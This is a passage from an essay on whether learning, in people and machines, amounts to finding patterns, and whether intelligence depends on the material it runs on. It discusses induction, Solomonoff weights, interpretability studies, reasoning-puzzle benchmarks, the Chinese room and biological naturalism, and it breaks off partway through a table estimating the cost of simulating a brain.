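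The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that "the future will resemble the past" is also too vague to settle what to expect. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that emeralds first examined in 2050 or later will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

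In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose between such rules. He treated every possible rule as a computer program, gave each program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and discarded the programs that conflict with the data. Each extra bit halves a rule's starting weight, so short rules start with an advantage.

Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. One rule is to keep doubling, which gives 32 next. Another comes from geometry. Put some points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the largest possible number of regions inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31. Suppose that the doubling program takes 20 bits and the geometrical one takes 26. Then the ratio of their weights is:

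2⁻²⁰ ÷ 2⁻²⁶ = 2⁶ = 64

The doubling rule is six bits shorter, so it starts with 64 times the weight of the other rule. If these were the only two rules, 32 would have a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. Observing 31 would eliminate the doubling rule and leave all the weight on the other.

Solomonoff's weights guarantee a limit on a learner's mistakes. Suppose a learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, always picking the digit with more of the remaining weight behind it. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of that weight. In the standard version, the weights add up to at most 1, and a true rule that takes 26 bits keeps its weight of 2⁻²⁶ throughout. The learner can therefore make no more than 26 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

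This is only a partial answer to Hume, because it assumes that the world follows a rule that some program could compute, and that short rules deserve more trust. It is also impossible to carry out in full, since no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print anything, so real learners can only approximate it.

The length of a rule also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for counting regions of a circle could make the geometrical rule the shorter one. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as the data accumulate, but with only five numbers it can determine the answer.

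Legg and Hutter used the same weights to turn their definition of intelligence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) is its intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a program could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ (mu) is one of these environments.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that runs μ.
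- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- Σ (sigma) means that the results for all the environments are added together.

Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe and nothing in one that takes 20 bits, while another agent does the reverse. This adds 0.9 ÷ 1,024 to the first agent's score and 0.9 ÷ 1,048,576 to the second's, which is 1/1,024 as much.

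The formula makes finding patterns central to intelligence, because an environment with a short program has regularities that an agent can exploit. But nobody can calculate K in general, and the formula ignores how long an agent takes to think. The formula is an ideal to compare real measures with and cannot be used as a practical test.

### Why every learner needs a bias

A preference for short rules is an inductive bias, and every learner needs some such bias. The mathematician David Wolpert proved this in 1996 with the no-free-lunch theorem.

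Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight ways. Suppose a learner has seen the right answer for six of these combinations. The answers to the other two could be yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. A learner that guesses "yes" both times gets two, one, one and none right across these four possibilities, an average of one out of two. A learner that guesses "no" both times or tosses a coin has the same average. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on combinations they haven't seen, whatever data they learned from.

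The theorem assumes that every possible rule is equally likely, and most possible rules have no pattern at all. Fewer than one in a thousand possible 900-dot pictures have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list. Nearly all the pictures people see come from that tiny, orderly minority. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, which look for the same features everywhere in an image. This suits photographs because an ear is still an ear when it moves to the left.

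Guerzhoy adds, following Hume, that whether learning from experience works at all depends on what our universe happens to be like. Someone who argues that a machine cannot learn something therefore needs evidence about that thing and about the machine's biases, not just a mathematical argument.

### A claimed proof that machines cannot learn to be humanlike

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, think mathematics does settle the question. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, but argue that building a humanlike mind by machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could finish the large cases.

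The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw on perfect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented. The method only has to work some of the time, and the resulting program only has to pick a humanlike behaviour a little more often than chance.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a yes or a no. Either a short, fast program is guaranteed to get every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to determine which.

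Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. You could run it on your examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program ever beat chance, you would know that a perfect program existed, and if it failed repeatedly, you could be confident that none did. You would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look humanlike in casual use but will fail rigorous tests. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* also says AI researchers have a history of confusing what they build with theories of the mind, or with minds.

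Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof, which applies Ingenia's method to Hirahara's examples even though those need not resemble anything that people do. A method might work on human behaviour, which is full of structure, and fail on arbitrary strings of bits. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a collection on which networks succeeded in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker than medium grey. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program could follow, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s.

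One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is almost as varied as Hirahara's examples. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Guerzhoy replies that nobody has shown people doing this in practice, and that the task becomes easier if the data include the intermediate steps. No learner could predict messages that someone scrambled with a secret key, but neither could a person without the key.

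Today's language models also raise a problem for the proof, because they predict human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that success is possible in simple situations but say it cannot scale up to situations of human complexity. But proving how fast difficulty grows with the size of a problem does not establish the size at which it becomes unmanageable, so the proof cannot show that existing machines have reached their limit.

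Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but doesn't show that machines can learn to be humanlike, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce language users in a manageable time, then either their appearance on Earth was an extreme fluke, or a widely held assumption about which problems are intractable is wrong. This argument counts against the view that producing intelligence is intractable by any means. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, which natural selection did not have.

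### Guesses that come before the data

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the idea that people learn by finding patterns in observations. He used to tell students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what they were supposed to observe. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he argued that a guess has to come first, and that people then use observations to refute bad guesses.

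The physicist David Deutsch, who develops Popper's view, remembers seeing thousands of dates in which the year began with "19". He had never seen an exception, but the first "20" did not surprise him. People knew how calendars worked, and they could use that explanation to predict when the run of 19s would end.

The calendar is a good objection to a learner that simply predicts that the longest run will continue, but a weaker one to Solomonoff's, because a program that counts upwards is also short and predicts the change. Solomonoff's learner also starts with all the rules and uses the data to eliminate some, rather than extracting rules from the data, which is close to what Popper recommended.

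Popper and Solomonoff do disagree about probability. Popper held that evidence never makes a theory more probable, and that scientists should prefer bold theories, which are improbable because they rule out so much. Solomonoff's method assigns every rule a probability and raises that probability as competing rules fail. Scientists who rely on a well-tested theory seem to be doing what Solomonoff describes, so it is hard to agree with Popper completely.

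Deutsch's more lasting point is that predicting differs from explaining. Sailors could predict the tides from tables long before anyone knew that the Moon's gravity caused them. An explanation also covers cases missing from the table, such as the tides on a planet with two moons. One can still call the law of gravity a pattern, but it is a pattern in how things would behave under many conditions, most of which nobody has observed. Deutsch believes a machine could create explanations, but that nobody yet knows how to program one to do it.

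In a 1960 paper, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all new knowledge comes from "blind variation and selective retention". The variations are guesses, and they are blind because whoever makes them cannot know in advance which will succeed, though they need not be random. A chess player who considers only sensible moves is using knowledge, but on Campbell's account that knowledge also came from earlier trial and selection.

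Variation and selection also occur inside a single body. When an infection begins, the immune cells that happen to recognise the invader multiply, with mutations that improve the fit. Erden and Faltings describe this process and the way a growing brain makes too many connections, then prunes the weak ones. Campbell's theory refines the pattern view by proposing how learners find patterns. It fits gradient descent less well, because gradient descent calculates a direction for each change instead of trying variations, though the calculation doesn't guarantee good results on unseen cases.

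### Innate structure, causes and efficiency

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from patterns alone. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A child might instead move the first "is" and say "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, although the simplest questions they hear fit both rules. Chomsky concludes that children are born expecting grammar to depend on the structure of phrases rather than the order of words.

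This is a claim about inductive bias, so it refines the pattern view. The disagreement is over how much of the bias is specific to language. In a 2023 newspaper essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, Chomsky added that systems like ChatGPT can learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, and so reveal nothing about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small language models on English and on altered versions of it, including some with shuffled words and some with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily, so they evidently share some biases with people, although nobody designed them to.

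The philosopher Jerry Fodor took innateness further. He argued that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and confirming it, and that nobody can form a hypothesis without already having the concepts to express it. He concluded that the basic concepts must be innate. Solomonoff's learner fits this description, because its programming language can express every rule it will consider. But a few basic instructions are enough to write any program, so the innate part could be very small.

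The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises a different problem, which is that correlations alone do not show what causes what. The Yale Review describes a neural network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors more often measure malignant lesions. The correlation was real and would have held in new photographs from the same clinics, but the ruler does not cause a lesion to be malignant.

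Pearl's point contradicts the pattern view if learners can only watch. Two different causal stories can produce the same correlations, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. But a learner who can add and remove the ruler will soon find that the lesion stays the same, which is itself a regularity. Language models cannot intervene during pre-training, but their training text describes millions of experiments by people who did. Guerzhoy therefore treats Pearl's objection as a claim about what models can learn from text, and says the same of LeCun's argument that they lack a model of the world.

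In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. By this standard, a chess master who needed one year to reach that level is more intelligent than an equally good one who needed ten, if both began with the same knowledge. This definition is compatible with the view that learning is finding and applying patterns, but it also considers how much evidence a learner needs, since one learner can need a hundred times as much as another to find the same pattern.

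### The charge that machines only match patterns

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the best-known version of the charge when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning.

Guerzhoy takes this as a comparison with older programs called n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words by counting what followed them in the past. Such a program can write plausible phrases but cannot add whole numbers of arbitrary length. Getting the first digit of 4,999,999 + 1 right requires carrying a 1 through every column, so a program that uses only the last few symbols will fail once the numbers are long enough.

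A neural network is not limited in this way, because universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can represent practically any smooth relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith reject the use of these theorems to support general machine intelligence. The theorems do leave a large gap, because they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Guerzhoy sorted the main sceptical arguments and found that many are about this gap, including several that seem to be about something deeper.

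Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more recent version of this charge, arguing that "statistical approximation" is not general intelligence. In contrast, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has argued that predicting the next word well enough requires a model of the world that the words describe. Both claims are about what happens inside the network, which researchers can now examine.

### What researchers have found inside networks

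In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. Their network added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

At first the network memorised. It got the training sums right and almost all the others wrong. After much more training it began to get the others right as well. Nanda and colleagues found that it had come to represent each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, at a handful of different speeds of rotation. It then combined the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

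cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The result gives the position of the hand after both turns, and the network outputs the number that matches it. The network could no longer add when the researchers deleted the parts of its activity that carried these rotations, but it did slightly better when they deleted everything else. Nobody had programmed it to use angles, though training did include a penalty on large weights. Without some such pressure, the networks kept memorising, as expected if learners need a bias towards simple rules.

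A few months earlier, Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, only about one in 10,000 of its predictions was illegal. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when they left every game that began with one of them, a quarter of all games, out of the training, the network did almost as well on those games.

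The researchers could read the board state from the network's internal activity, with fewer than 2% of squares wrong. When they altered that activity to match a board with one disc flipped, the network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. The network was therefore using its record of the board to choose moves.

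Both networks were small and learned one task. In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for something similar in full-sized language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. They used puzzles such as "dog cup dog, sun hat sun, pen key …", where the answer is "pen". The words are unrelated, so the model has to notice that the third repeats the first. Yang and colleagues found three groups of components that work in turn:

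- Early components replace each word with a marker for its role, such as "first item".
- Middle components predict which marker should come next.
- Late components look up the word that belongs to that marker.

Disabling these components made the models worse at the puzzles. Critics had long said that neural networks lacked this ability to use variables.

Other studies found less orderly methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One unit might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, another when it ends in a particular digit, and many such responses combine to produce the correct answer. This process differs from both memorising answers and using the method taught at school.

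In the same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes in New York. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers included impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%.

Training can produce general procedures or a patchwork that works until conditions change. Finding either in one network does not show how another network works, or how the same network handles another task.

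### Puzzles that can grow

Researchers look for the difference by testing models' behaviour. The Yale Review describes arithmetic problems to which Apple researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. All the models tested did substantially worse when such remarks were added. A model that subtracts the five has matched a pattern in the wording, where a number after "but" often has to be subtracted.

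*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. Someone who understands the method can solve any size with enough patience.

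The reasoning models of early 2025 did well with small stacks, but their accuracy dropped sharply with larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy, for example, fell towards zero from about eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size where accuracy dropped, although they were well below their output limits. Including the method in the instructions didn't help.

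In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without leaving anyone in the wrong company. Claude could almost perfectly solve five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had therefore seen few examples.

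Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, found serious faults in the tests. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which has no solution. The tests also required long answers, and a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, several models nearly always succeeded.

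Including impossible puzzles was a plain error, but Lawsen's other points explain less. At ten tokens a move, a solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi needs about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early on their own. The short program that solves the puzzle is also in many textbooks, so writing it may show recall more than reasoning, and Lawsen ran only a few trials.

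*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both puzzles and partly supported each side. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when they could work in smaller steps, so the length of the answer did not fully explain their difficulty. But once the researchers removed the impossible cases, models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

People would also slip somewhere in a list of 1,023 moves if they had to write it out without disks or notes, but they would be unlikely to fail at the same point if they had the method in front of them and time to check each step. The experiments are good evidence that the models of 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably and that familiarity affected what they could do, but poor evidence that the models had no procedures at all.

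### Two meanings of "pattern"

Whether learning is finding and applying patterns depends on how broadly "pattern" is defined. In Dennett's sense, a pattern is any regularity that allows a shorter description. The law of gravity is a pattern, and so are the rules of Othello, the effect of moving a ruler, and the method for adding numbers of any length. Anything a learner could use in a new case must be a regularity of some kind, since otherwise past experience would be no guide to that case. Under this definition, the thesis is nearly trivial. No experiment could refute it, and saying "it only finds patterns" would not distinguish a language model from Newton.

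If a pattern means a surface resemblance to past examples, the thesis is false of people, who could expect the year 2000 without having seen a year like it. It is also false of some machines. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 and 3 + 34 look nothing alike, but the network in Nanda's experiment answered 37 to both, and it also correctly answered sums it had never seen. This narrow definition does fit the ruler and the kiwis, so the criticism is fair for particular machines on particular tasks.

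Learners differ in how deep a pattern they can find, how much experience they need, and how far they can apply what they find beyond the cases they learned from. Evolved brains and trained networks can both be measured in these ways, and finding patterns doesn't disqualify either from being a learner.

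## Whether intelligence depends on what it is made of

Evolved brains are made of living cells, while trained networks run on silicon chips. If substrate independence is true, this difference does not matter to intelligence, which depends only on how a system is organised. Most philosophers who argue about materials are mainly concerned with consciousness, meaning felt experience, or with understanding. Consciousness and understanding could depend on material even if intelligence does not, since a system could conceivably learn and solve problems as well as a person does without feeling anything.

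### Arguments that the material does not matter

Turing's argument concerns machines that move in distinct steps. One example is a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless someone holds a lever, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table describes the wheel completely by listing its next position for each combination of wheel and lever positions. A digital computer that stores this table can predict the wheel's behavior. The same computer can imitate any other machine of this kind if it has that machine's table, enough storage and enough time.

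Turing argued that the use of electricity in both brains and computers is not an important similarity. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer, was entirely mechanical, but with enough time and storage it could have done whatever an electronic computer does.

Extending this to brains assumes that a computer can calculate everything a brain does that matters. Turing proved that one universal machine can compute whatever any machine of the same type can, and that some functions are beyond all of them. He did not prove the assumption about brains, although *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that philosophers often say he did. Nobody knows whether a complete theory of the brain would need functions that Turing's machines cannot compute. Even if it did, intelligence might not need them, since there is no generally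 accepted example of a problem that people can solve and computers provably cannot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines multiple realizability as the thesis that many different physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if an octopus and a person can both be in pain although their brains are very different, then pain cannot be identical to one type of brain state. He proposed functionalism instead, the view that a state is pain because of the role it plays, including what causes it and how it affects behaviour.

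This argument assumes that the octopus and the person are in the same state and that their brains differ in ways that matter. It also extends a conclusion about animals to machines. Octopuses, crows and people arrange their neurons differently, but they all have neurons, so comparing animals cannot show that silicon could support intelligence.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines a surgeon replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that receive and send the same electrical and chemical signals, until your whole brain is silicon. You behave normally throughout. If the silicon brain had no experiences, yours must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

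If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a full experience and none. If it faded, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might see a faint pink where you see bright red. Joe would still sincerely describe the red as vivid, because the chips preserve everything that leads to speech and judgment. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

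The puzzle about Joe is only about consciousness. The thought experiment assumes that the chips work, so Joe can solve every problem that you can and is just as intelligent. But it gives no reason to think that chips could do a neuron's job. Chalmers says that if glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, the surgeon will replace those too. If silicon could not do a neuron's job, Chalmers's principle would still be true, but it would not apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar cells can have the right organisation.

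### Whether silicon could do a neuron's job

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realization is common, and put the burden of proof on those who think it is. They count something as multiple realization only if "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways". In Shapiro's example, a waiter's corkscrew and one with two wings count because they use different mechanisms to pull corks, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not, because they work in the same way.

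Many supposed cases of different animal brains producing the same mental state come from describing the mental state loosely and the brains in detail. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that an octopus's brain and a person's have a lot in common if we describe them as loosely as we describe pain. If we describe both pain and brains in detail, the octopus's pain probably differs from the person's as well.

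This is a good objection to Putnam's evidence but a weaker one to substrate independence. Seth (2025) points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a new material could work without any multiple realization if it had all the same relevant causes and effects. A perfect silicon neuron would be like the aluminium corkscrew. Some problem-solving meets even the stricter standard. A chess program that examines millions of positions and a grandmaster who considers a few dozen both find good moves, by very different methods.

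A more basic objection is that no perfect silicon neuron could exist. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that two systems can be functionally similar only to some degree. If a chip responds a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, it has not done exactly the same thing. Such differences would add up as the surgeon replaced more neurons, so Joe's behaviour would change slightly, and there would be less reason to think that his experience stayed the same.

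*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) adds evidence from biology. Neurons do much more than fire or stay silent. Nitric oxide, for example, passes through cell membranes and affects neurons that have no direct connection to its source, so a replacement chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including the startle response. Seth describes a study suggesting that some electrical spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so the same spike can both send a signal and help protect the cell. Cao thinks evolution has entangled the brain's functions so thoroughly that few other materials could perform all of them.

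Cao and Godfrey-Smith make a strong case that nobody could copy a particular brain exactly in silicon, but intelligence survives much larger changes than those they describe. A person's reaction time varies by tens of milliseconds from one attempt to the next, and identical twins can both learn algebra even though their brains differ in many details. Chalmers similarly replies that, because brains are noisy, a replacement only has to give a response that the original might have given. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, so small differences compound over the years. That would make a person with a silicon brain a different person from the original, as one twin differs from the other, but not necessarily a less capable one.

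Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities in other materials, but has doubts about reproducing a whole mind. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) suggests that the make-up of nervous systems may matter a great deal to feeling and much less to intelligence. The essay focuses on slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. Similar rhythms occur in flies, bees and octopuses, where they also vary with sleep, anaesthesia and attention.

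These rhythms may affect thinking too, since people can do better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp makes one slow rhythm more synchronised. Godfrey-Smith objects that a computer can calculate what a rhythm would do but does not have charged particles flowing back and forth across membranes. If experience consists partly of that flow, the calculation leaves that part out. But if the rhythm helps memory by making certain neurons fire together, a program can reproduce that effect or store memories in another way.

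### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, accepts for the sake of argument that a program could produce all the right answers. He imagines an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes back Chinese answers as good as a native speaker's. Because the person is doing what a computer does and still understands no Chinese, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

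The usual reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work mentally and leave the room. The person would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders can say that one head would then hold two sets of abilities, and that the English speaker has no access to the set that understands Chinese. Searle thinks only someone already committed to the idea that programs can think would believe this.

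Whether or not a program can understand, Searle's Chinese room argument cannot show that it lacks intelligence in the sense of being able to solve problems, because the argument starts from a room that answers as well as a person. Searle distinguishes this kind of ability from intentionality, which is a mental state's being about something. He writes that a desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality".

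Searle also leaves open whether something without neurons could think. He accepts that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and he calls it "an empirical question" whether some other chemistry has those powers. He objects to the claim that running a program is enough for thought whatever the computer is made of, even if it is made of water pipes, or of toilet paper and small stones.

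In support, Searle remarks that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, a simulation of a fire burns nothing down, and a simulation of lactation produces no milk. He sees no reason to expect a simulation of thought to produce thought.

Whether a simulation does what the real process does depends on what the process produces. A simulated storm produces only a description of water. But a reader commenting on the blog post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* pointed out that a simulated pocket calculator really does add, because it gives the same total as a real one would.

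Problem-solving is much more like addition, where a simulation produces a real sum, than like rain, where a simulation makes nothing wet. A proof from a simulated mathematician would be as valid as one from a living mathematician. The same holds for a diagnosis, a chess move or a plan for a bridge. Some tasks also need a physical result, and a simulated hand cannot open a real jar. But working out how to open the jar produces instructions that a computer can send to a mechanical hand.

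Searle would reply that the computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer, and that its output is a sum only because people interpret it as one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar position, that even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. This may be right about meaning, but the computer can solve the problem either way. An autopilot's calculations keep an aeroplane level even if nobody on board looks at the numbers.

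Consciousness is harder to classify. A simulation of a brain in pain would suffer if pain is like a sum, which is real even when a simulation computes it, but not if pain is like wetness, which a simulation of water lacks. People who disagree about conscious machines often disagree about which comparison is right, and nobody has found an experiment that would settle it.

### Biological naturalism

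Seth defends a form of biological naturalism on which only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He bases this on two ideas, that brain activity is closely tied to metabolism and that brains exist to keep bodies alive. The second is close to the argument from autopoiesis.

Seth does not extend the view to intelligence. He uses Legg and Hutter's definition, under which intelligence concerns what a system can do, whereas consciousness concerns whether being that system feels like anything. The two are separate in principle, though he allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some kinds of intelligence. If consciousness were necessary for general intelligence, a machine without it would keep failing at certain problems, and researchers could look for those failures.

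Critics have asked what exactly life contributes. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) complains that biological naturalists do not always explain which property computers lack or why it should matter.

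*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect constraints, which clarifies what such views could mean for intelligence. Under a direct constraint, the biological mechanism is itself part of what consciousness is, so nothing else could replace it. Under an indirect constraint, only the mechanism's role matters, but nothing else can physically play that role.

It makes little sense to define an ability by the material that produces it. A machine that multiplies correctly can multiply, even though it has no cells. Material could still matter indirectly if only biological tissue can support the learning that general intelligence requires. That is a prediction about performance, and a sufficiently capable machine would refute it.

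Few objections to machine consciousness imply a limit on what a machine can do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen of them by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, how it turns inputs into outputs, or its physical construction. Three, including the claim that minds compute something no digital computer can, concern inputs and outputs. The other eleven could be true of a machine that answered every question as well as a person.

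### Whether networks represent things as brains do

If organisation matters more than material, brains and networks that learn the same task might organise what they learn in similar ways. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues tested this with networks trained to recognise objects in pictures. They showed the same pictures to the networks and to macaque monkeys, and recorded activity in a region near the end of the monkeys' visual pathway. They tried to predict each recording from a weighted sum of the activity in a network's units. The best network predicted about half of the variation that was not noise, although it had not been trained on brain data. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the recordings.

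Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported something similar for language in 2021. They compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to text. Models that were better at predicting the next word matched the recordings better, and in some datasets the best model predicted almost all the variation that was not noise.

Later work has made these results look less impressive. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made moments apart resemble each other. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that many studies had split neighbouring moments between the data used for fitting and the data used for testing. With the data split this way, a trivial model based only on which moments were close together predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

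A network can predict brain activity fairly well and still classify images differently from people. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always called it a cat, while standard networks usually classified it by its texture, as an elephant.

Part of the disagreement is about what "similar" should mean. Suppose a brain has two cells, one for animals and one for the colour red, and a network has two units for the same things. They respond to four pictures with these strengths:

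| Picture | Brain: animal cell, red cell | Network: animal unit, red unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cat | 10, 1 | 1, 10 |
| Blue cat | 10, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Red car | 0, 1 | 0, 10 |
| Blue car | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

By Yamins's method, the match is perfect, because multiplying the network's animal unit by 10 and dividing its red unit by 10 gives the brain's responses exactly. Another common method compares which pictures each system treats as alike. The brain's responses to the red cat and the blue cat are 1 apart, while its responses to the red cat and the red car are 10 apart. In the network, these distances are 10 and 1. Across all six pairs of pictures, the two sets of distances have a correlation of about −0.5, so by this method the brain and the network are rather unlike each other.

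Both methods are valid, but the first tests whether the same information is present, while the second measures how prominent each part of it is. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that learning the same task can lead cells and silicon to pick out some of the same information. Cao doubts that silicon could reproduce a whole mind, but counts such networks as fairly successful alternative ways of realising narrow abilities. A poor match would not be evidence against a machine's intelligence, because a machine might solve the same problems with quite different representations.

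### Possible in principle and practical on real hardware

Turing claimed that, "considerations of speed apart", one computer can do the work of any other. In the Chinese room, a person carries out a program by hand, and the difference in speed is enormous. DeepSeek's network uses about 37 billion of its weights to produce each token, which takes roughly 74 billion additions and multiplications. At one a second, the person would need about 2,300 years to produce a single token. The room is possible in principle, but too slow for anyone outside to receive a reply in their lifetime.

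The same gap appears in the question of whether a computer could simulate a brain, which depends on how much detail the simulation needs. The table takes its figures for computation per neuron from the estimate of evolution's computing. It assumes a brain of 100 billion neurons and chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second without delays in getting data. The last row assumes 10²⁶ atoms and one operation per atom every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

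| What the simulation includes | Operations per second | Chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neurons | 10¹⁴ | A tenth of one |
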